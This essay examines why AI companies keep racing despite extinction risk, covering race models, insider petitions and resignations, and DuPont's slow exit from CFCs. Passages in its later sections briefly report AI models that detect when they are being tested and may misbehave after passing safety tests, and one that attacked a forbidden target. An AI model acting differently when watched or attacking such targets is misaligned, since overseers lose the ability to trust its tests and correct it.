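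OpenAI had a similar arrangement, which was tested in November 2023. A non-profit board controlled the business and owed its duty to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees also held shares they expected to sell soon at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

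A law firm's review later found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a board ordered a halt because of a clear danger, since more of the staff might support that decision. But it shows that a board with full legal authority can still be unable to use it if the staff can leave for another employer.

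In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. A safety committee can withhold a model from release.

Anthropic's rules give its employees a formal say in choosing one of the four directors named by the trust. If the board's nominating committee rejects the trust's choice for that seat, the staff vote on it. Many of them own shares and would lose money in a long pause, but they also know more about the danger than most investors do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the risks fear executives will put profit before safety.

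## What changes when rivals would carry on?

A company that stops while its rivals carry on falls behind, and one of those rivals may still build the same dangerous system. This can lead every developer in a race to take risks that all of them would rather avoid. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a small mathematical model to show how this happens in *Racing to the Precipice*.

### How a race wears down safety

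In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

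For example, two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 might both begin with a safety level of 0.8, neither knowing its own capability or its rival's. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But if it wins, the risk of disaster is now 1 percentage point higher, and since it would have won half the time anyway, it loses 0.005. The team therefore makes the cut, and its rival does the same. They keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut of 0.01 would both be 0.005.

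The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and neither team is more likely to win than before. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, down from 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe.

With n teams, each unit of safety given up gains a team se/µ and costs it 1/n. Setting these equal gives

s = µ/(en)

with complete safety whenever the formula gives more than 1. A larger µ makes the race safer, because capability then matters more than cutting corners. If µ were 2 in the example, both teams would keep complete safety.

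Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

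Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Companies could lower it by sharing the prize, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to such a promise. Extra teams usually add to the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and when there are many teams, the best one is seldom weak.

Knowledge is dangerous in this model because teams can use it to work out how much risk they need to take. Suppose e is 1 and a team knows that it leads by 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could overtake it with a level just under 0.2, and would do so because it prefers a slim chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore drops to 0.3, where the rival could overtake only by giving up all safety. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so the closest races are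 the most dangerous.

### Would a worse disaster make rivals stop?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that seeing a catastrophic risk would not stop companies once a race has begun. Suppose the first company to deploy a powerful AI gains 100, there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI causes a disaster in which each company loses 1,000, and each company expects its rival to deploy if it waits. Deploying first gives a company an average of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, while waiting gives it −200. If each company would lose 10,000 in the disaster, the figures are −1,920 and −2,000. Deploying is better by 80 in both cases, because the company faces the disaster whoever causes it. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. He predicts that smaller disasters will not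 slow the race either, since the prize still goes to whoever is first.

The argument holds only if the rival would deploy anyway and be just as dangerous. If the rival would also wait, the choice is between −120 for deploying and 0 for waiting, so the company should wait. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's assume the rival will accelerate.

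*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change the speed of their AI development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, on a scale where AI's maximum speed is 1, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

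A firm that slows to the speed of safety by itself gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both firms slow, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress does it less damage. What happens depends on how these two amounts compare with the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a constant rate of disaster:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing pays better than pacing, and the firms cannot sustain a slower speed together.
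- Between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing by both firms is not stable, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival raced on.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Both firms would do better if both paced. But if a firm with a small lead slows while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races. That difference of 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going.

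A greater danger can stop a race between firms that can respond to each other, but not a race in which a single move decides the outcome. AI companies have released one system after another for years while watching their rivals closely, which is more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tan's model would fit better if one system could give its owner a permanent lead. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, so firms that cared about anyone else would slow down more readily than their model predicts.

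They reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about information. If a firm can hide its strongest model for long enough, it can build a lead before its rival notices, and in the middle range pacing then breaks down. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards, so they can use information only to judge how much risk to take. Companies that hope to hold each other to a slower pace have more need to see each other's progress.

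### What one company's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much one company could achieve by slowing down alone. The paper models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies put half their computing power into making AI more capable, get through this period in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent.

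The companies race because each needs a larger safety gain to justify a delay than the group would. Under the common rule, one more month is worth taking if it lowers the total danger by 0.25 per cent, which makes up for a month's delay in profits. A racing company wants a reduction of 8.3 per cent. The delay in profits still accounts for 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 points arise because the company counts only a third of the danger it causes, since the other two-thirds falls on its rivals, and 7.5 because it fears losing the commercial prize.

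If one company cuts its research almost to nothing, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Measures that make AI safer without limiting speed also achieve less than one might expect. When every company raises the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, they all race faster, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent.

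The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Li Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. We therefore cannot use the model to judge how dangerous the real race is. It does give some reason to think that one company stopping alone could help, but with a smaller prize, a slight slowdown by one company would make the others speed up.

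### "If we stop, someone less careful wins"

Many people defend staying in the AI race by arguing that a less careful rival would win if they left. This argument can be right, but it depends on numbers that the people who make it seldom give.

Suppose a company's only rival would build a powerful AI with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if the company left. If the company stays, it wins half the time, and its own AI carries a risk of 10 per cent. The race makes the rival hurry, which raises the rival's risk to 25 per cent. The total risk is

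½ × 10% + ½ × 25% = 17.5%

so staying helps. But if the race makes both of them hurry more, and the risks are 15 and 30 per cent, the total is 22.5 per cent and the company would do better to leave. In both cases the company is more careful than its rival, and even more careful than the rival would be without competition.

Whether staying helps also depends on the company's chance of winning. If the risk is 10 per cent when the company wins and 25 per cent when a rival wins, staying helps only if the company's chance of winning is more than a third. If those risks are 15 and 30 per cent, its chance must be more than two-thirds.

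The calculation also assumes that the loser never finishes. If both companies build their systems, and either system could independently cause a catastrophe, risks of 10 and 25 per cent combine to give 32.5 per cent. The company could then justify staying only if its presence cut the rival's risk from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent.

To use the argument honestly, a company would need to estimate the risk if its rival worked alone, the risk from each of them while racing, its own chance of winning, and whether winning would stop the rival. It would have to estimate its own risk under the pressure of the race, not with unlimited time. It would also need to consider how rivals would respond if it left. They might relax, as they do in Li Gan's model, or they might hire its staff, take over its customers and go faster.

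A company is also a poor judge of whether it is more careful than its rivals. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if either of two companies works alone and 25 per cent if they race, but each believes that its own risk alone is 10 per cent. Both stay in the race for the sake of safety, which raises the risk from 20 to 25 per cent. A company could stop racing without leaving the field, either by staying in business with its existing models or by continuing its safety work while it slows everything else.

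### The same argument about China

Governments can use the replacement argument too. Tan cites strategic analyses, circulating among policymakers, that describe rigorous safety testing as an "alignment tax" and too great a burden for the United States while it competes with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

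People who say that China must not win may mean that Chinese developers would be less careful, or that China's government would misuse an AI that worked perfectly. Carelessness changes the risk figures, whereas fear of misuse is a form of enmity and can reverse the decision on whether to stay in the race. In the earlier case, staying raised the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 22.5 per cent, but it is still the better choice for a country that thinks a rival's safe success would be half as bad as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as 1, leaving has an expected harm of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Staying has an expected harm of 0.4, made up of 0.225 from the risk of catastrophe and 0.175 from the 35 per cent chance that the rival succeeds safely. Such a country will race even though it knows that racing makes a catastrophe more likely. If the other country thinks the same way, both will keep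 cutting their precautions, as the two hostile teams did.

The case for racing also depends on the assumption that winning would bring safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, and that solving alignment removes only one of them. Somebody could misuse a well-aligned system long after the race was over. They also doubt that the race is winner-takes-all. If it isn't, coming second is less bad, and a country has less reason to take a large risk to come first.

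Rival states may not have to race, even if they care only about themselves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. Competition with China is an even weaker reason for American companies to race one another. If they all had a comfortable lead over China, they could give up some of it without letting China win, though each would need to know that the others were doing the same.

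### Can a careful developer crowd out dangerous products?

A company might keep competing in AI to offer customers a safe alternative. Joshua Gans studied this plan after the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. He deliberately chose favourable assumptions: safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible and cheap to make, and some funders will give up profit to have it built. The developer they fund wants as few people as possible to use AGI without safety limits, but it must cover its costs.

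Gans explains why the plan fails in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* A for-profit company with no competitor would sell both safe and unrestricted AGI, and charge more for the unrestricted kind. Suppose 40 customers would pay $100 for unrestricted AGI but only $40 for safe AGI, and another 60 would pay $50 for either. The for-profit company earns $7,000 by charging $100 for unrestricted AGI and $50 for safe AGI. A developer that sells only safe AGI can earn at most $4,000, by charging everyone $40. The for-profit company can therefore spend more on the race to develop AGI, and will probably win it.

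If the careful developer builds AGI first, a latecomer will stay out, and the plan will work, if competition from safe AGI would leave the latecomer unable to recover its costs. Gans thinks it more likely that the latecomer would still make a profit. It would sell only unrestricted AGI and would have to cut its price to compete with safe AGI, so more people would use unrestricted AGI than if the latecomer had faced no competition. The careful developer could avoid this by charging so much that hardly anyone bought its product, but then it would achieve nothing. Gans concludes that such a developer has no reason to try hard to be first.

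Gans's explanation changed slightly between versions of the paper. The earlier one, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, concludes that the careful developer has "neither the incentive nor ability" to limit unrestricted products once it is competing with them. In the journal version, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, the developer could limit them, but only at a "prohibitive financial cost". Funders prepared to lose enormous sums might therefore be able to limit these products, even though a developer that must break even could not.

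The result is about harm from products that customers use. It does not cover a system that escapes during testing, which is less likely when a careful developer runs the test. It also leaves out the benefits of safety methods that rivals copy and of advice that leads to better laws. But it removes one common reason for staying in the race, which is that a good product will drive out bad ones. Gans thought lasting safety would probably require a global project run by governments.

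### What people do in experiments

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe kind. This suggests that the company most likely to neglect safety is one that is losing, even if it was careful while it led.

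Earlier experiments, designed with climate change in mind, had the shared disaster but not the race. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise they all risked losing it.

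| Risk of losing everything if the group fell short | Average kept by someone who paid nothing, if the group fell short | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. At a risk of 10 per cent, paying nothing was the better choice. At 90 per cent, everyone gained if the group succeeded, yet half the groups failed because some players paid too little and left the others to make up the difference.

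Milinski's groups knew exactly how much they had to pay to avoid the disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared groups that knew this threshold with groups that knew only the range in which it lay. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the disaster, even when they were unsure how bad it would be, but cooperation collapsed in groups that knew only the range.

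Suppose ten players will each lose €15 if together they buy too few units of protection, which are €1 each. If they know they need 150 units and have bought 149, whoever buys the last one avoids losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, another unit lowers the chance of disaster by about 1 percentage point, which saves each player about 15 cents on average. The group saves €1.50 for €1, but the player who buys the unit loses about 85 cents on average.

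In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was below a certain level and fail when it was above, and behaviour in the laboratory changed sharply around that level. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews this research, reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

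AI companies face a similar uncertainty, since nobody knows how capable a system must be before its makers lose control of it. If the experiments carry over, evidence that shows more precisely where the danger begins would restrain companies more than evidence that the disaster would be worse. The comparison is loose, though. The players risked only a few euros and won no prize for paying less than the others, so companies have a stronger temptation to carry on. On the other hand, there are only a few leading companies, they deal with one another for years, and their executives could die in the disaster.

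Role-playing games are closer to the real setting but measure less. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of "Intelligence Rising", played between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in all. Players acted as governments and technology companies trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. An interviewer from outside the project then asked the three lead facilitators what patterns they had noticed.

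The facilitators recalled that the companies usually ended up racing and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Cooperation generally came only when governments imposed it, and even then deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players with strong reasons to compete. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, which is when the replacement argument is weakest. Players stole AI models or technical secrets in almost every game, so a country that speeds up to stay ahead may also speed up its rival.

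These are three people's recollections, not counts of what happened. The designers built the game around a race, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so the players' racing is weak evidence that companies will race. The games are more useful for showing how an agreement might fail. A company that promised to slow down could keep racing in secret, and its rivals would have to decide whether to believe the promise.

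## Why do people who see the danger go on building?

Many people who build frontier AI say openly that it could kill everyone, so ignorance of the danger does not explain why they continue. Competition is part of the explanation. The builders also give their own reasons, and outsiders suggest less flattering ones.

### What the builders say they believe

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) recalls that Sam Altman spoke that year of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, and that Dario Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. Amodei's figure was for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, including one caused by misuse, and not for extinction alone.

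In June 2023 a Yale University institute polled 119 chief executives, mostly from companies that use AI rather than build it. Forty-two per cent said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five or ten years, and 58 per cent said that could never happen. The word "potential" could mean anything from a tiny chance to a large one.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, one version of a question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent from 1,321 answers. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Across the versions of the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to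 *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of how the survey framed its questions and of its funding links to effective altruism, a movement that has focused increasingly on AI as a threat to humanity. Framing does matter. In 2024 a University College London team that included Karanam asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and only 3 per cent put existential risk first. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a researcher can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

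On 28 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI all signed.

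The CBS News headline *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* went further than the statement itself. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and their comments show how much they disagreed about using that option. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that trying to control it could do more harm than good.

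Jacob Coxon, another signatory, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw the posts.

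Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to align a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

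By November, more than two dozen sources had told Mills, a reporter at Axios, about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

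The signatories and Mills's sources all chose to speak, so we can't tell from them what share of staff is worried. Self-selection can make a large difference. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate on nearly the same question was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure.

### The reasons they give

The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI because it might remove other threats to humanity, which is much the same reason Bostrom gave in 2003. Häggström follows Aaronson in calling the maximum risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter".

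A person who agreed with both Aaronson's limit and Hubinger's estimate would have to stop building, since the estimate is at least five times the limit. The benefits also don't justify hurrying while a delay could still make AI safer. Häggström also objects that AI companies have not asked for the consent of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. A taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes can at least ask the passengers.

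Others continue because they want a careful company at the frontier. Coxon gave this as the main reason at Anthropic, where he said staff understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly". A company with a leading model can try out safeguards that others may copy, and governments are more likely to listen to it. But Häggström points out that people have used this reasoning repeatedly. The founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led others to found Anthropic and then xAI. Each attempt to put somebody more responsible in charge added a competitor. Whether adding one lowers the risk depends on the figures in the replacement argument.

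Safety researchers also need advanced models to study. They could not have used the models of 2023 to learn how hundreds of capable agents divide up an attack. The newest models can do some of the research too. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote in a comment on the petition that he no longer writes code, because Claude runs experiments for him faster than he ever could.

This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to the strongest existing models, but a weaker one for training stronger models before the researchers have finished working with the existing ones. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams already have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. The AI tools that help safety researchers also speed up the work that creates those risks. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, said the tools had significantly increased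 his team's rate of progress.

Finally, people keep building because they believe safeguards will be ready in time. This belief has some support, since Astra behaved much better in OpenAI's tests than the model before it. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google working on how people can oversee advanced AI, calls oversight a "tractable problem". But he signed the petition because the work needs more time. His colleague Xerxes Dotiwalla said developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

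### The reasons others suggest

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to find an argument more convincing when it supports what one already wants. In one experiment, the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the same file on a motorcycle accident and had each argue for one side. The students could earn a bonus by accurately predicting the judge's award, but those who argued for the injured rider still predicted about $14,500 more than those who argued against him.

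AI developers have far more at stake than those students, though nobody has shown how much the bias affects them. According to TechSpot, Coxon said that senior employees were more worried. They usually have the most to lose from a halt, so they should be the least worried if wishful thinking mainly affected beliefs about the danger. Wishful thinking may have more effect on the belief that the world is safer with their own company in the lead. Coxon told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

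Money gives staff a direct reason to stay. Anthropic's employees must work there for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four months. Axios contrasts him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once they owned their stock. Money may have delayed their departures, but they had also had longer to become alarmed. Money can't explain everyone who stays, because staff at these companies could find well-paid work elsewhere. Some may value the status of working on the most advanced models more than the pay, though that motive would be harder to detect.

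A company may also seem confident because the people who doubted it have left. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune (2026) lists both, along with Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. In a group of 1,000 equally worried researchers, half might think that working inside a company makes AI safer. If the other half leave or never join, almost everyone inside will agree that staying is right, although nobody has changed their mind.

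Selection of this kind does not remove people who fear AI. Hubinger stayed, and Leike now works at Anthropic, as does Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose argument about power-seeking AI Thorstad criticises. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, announced in September 2026 that he now saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon. He said in the same announcement that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). These people all believe they can do more good inside such organisations.

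Gradual change makes it hard to choose a moment to leave or to stop. Coxon told Axios that models detecting when they are being tested had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact" of the work. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that rapid progress kept surprising her, however often she revised her predictions. Each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, and the added risk may look tolerable every time. Häggström warns that even a 2 per cent limit on extinction risk gives little protection if companies apply it to each release separately. If 35 releases each carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity's chance of surviving them all would be just under 50 per cent.

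Some of those who continue think the danger is small. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and skilled forecasters mostly put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at between about one in a million and 37 per cent, and months of debate did little to bring their estimates closer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes such gaps partly to different definitions of doom and different assumptions about how AI will develop and how hard alignment will be. Honest disagreement can explain why someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent keeps building, but not why Hubinger stays.

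### Could the warnings be marketing?

AI companies also have something to gain from frightening people. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that sceptics see the warnings as part of a push to make the products seem all-powerful, and both companies were preparing to sell shares when Coxon resigned. Strict licensing could also favour established companies, because small rivals would find it harder to pay for compliance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) strengthens these suspicions by reporting Altman's statement that OpenAI helped to shape the petition's language. The petition asked governments to act and did not commit any company to slow down.

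Executives who use fear as marketing should express more of it in public than in private. Coxon, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), claims that executives do the opposite, choosing sensible-sounding words for the press but voicing fear privately. Internal messages could confirm or refute this if a court or a legislature obtained them.

Another test is what people give up. Those who sign a petition that their employer endorses give up very little, whereas Coxon gave up shares that he would have owned two months later. He still held shares in OpenAI, but his posts were hardly meant to raise their price. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is also bad publicity for a company that sells itself mainly on safety, though it could still impress an investor who cares only about how powerful the product is.

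Altman urged the US Senate to adopt licensing in 2023, then told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The reversal is evidence against a steady plan to use licensing to keep out competitors, since a company with that plan should have kept asking for it. It is also evidence against a steady belief that AI was too dangerous to build without a licence. It fits a company that changes its position with the political climate.

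Marketing can't explain why people with nothing to sell, such as Hinton after he left Google, have given warnings. It also can't explain why executives at most of the larger technology companies, which sell AI too, have played down the risk of extinction. But a sincere warning can be useful to a company, and its public relations staff may repeat it for their own reasons. The warnings are better evidence of what individuals believe than of what their companies will do.

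### Convincing a company

A researcher can resign based on a private judgement, but a company stops only when somebody with the authority to stop it is convinced, and that person usually has to justify the decision to directors, investors and staff. Hubinger leads the relevant research at Anthropic, but Amodei runs the company. A chief executive who accepts that AI may be catastrophic in general can still doubt that the next training run is the dangerous one. An estimated 10 per cent risk over a decade does not identify which run to cancel. A finding about a particular model, such as an attack on a forbidden target, gives a manager something definite to act on.

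Such findings may not reach the people who need them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them (quoted in The Hill). They also wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Barrabi, 2024, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*). Employees may also keep quiet because each thinks the others are less worried. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the 2026 petition partly to establish "common knowledge", so that people who might need to coordinate would know that others saw the need too.

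Even when the evidence reaches the right person, the outcome depends on whether the company requires proof of danger or evidence of safety. Suppose a model passes 100 safety tests without misbehaving. If it misbehaves 1 per cent of the time, it still has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 100, and a better chance if it can recognise a test. A manager who wants proof of danger before stopping has none, and will go ahead. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and 100 tests are not enough to meet that standard.

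## Did companies and scientists stop in earlier cases?

In 1975 the American chemical company DuPont publicly promised to stop making one of its best-known products if evidence showed that it was dangerous. AI companies have since made similar conditional promises. DuPont took thirteen years to announce that it would stop, and meanwhile it released another chemical that its own staff knew to be toxic. Scientists have sometimes stopped much sooner, when they only suspected danger, though they usually had less money at stake.

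### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from the sun's ultraviolet rays. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

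*Du Pont*, a critical paper from the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes DuPont's newspaper advertisement of June 1975, which said the company was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that CFCs harmed health by depleting ozone. The promise left DuPont to judge which evidence was reputable. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale".

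DuPont's customers began giving up CFCs before DuPont did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that the consumer-goods company Johnson Wax gave up CFC sprays in 1975, others followed, and US agencies then phased out most uses of CFCs in aerosols. European governments rejected the American approach. American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market and had too many factories, which kept prices low for more than a decade. DuPont therefore learned early that stopping was expensive when foreign rivals did not stop too.

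The evidence also weakened for a time. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits after a scientific report predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 per cent of the ozone. By 1983 newer reports had cut the estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. In a position statement, DuPont pointed out that world production had stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. The company stopped funding research on substitutes. Its chemists had found several by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

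In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. The next year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. DuPont announced in September 1986 that it would support international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve production by about the end of the century.

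Early in 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont of its old promise. The chairman, Richard Heckert, answered that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Then an international panel reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3 per cent over some densely populated areas since 1969. Within a week DuPont's managers decided to phase out CFCs entirely, and the company announced the decision three weeks after Heckert's refusal. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put the company's CFC sales at $600 million a year, about 2 per cent of its revenue. DuPont set no date for ending production but hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years.

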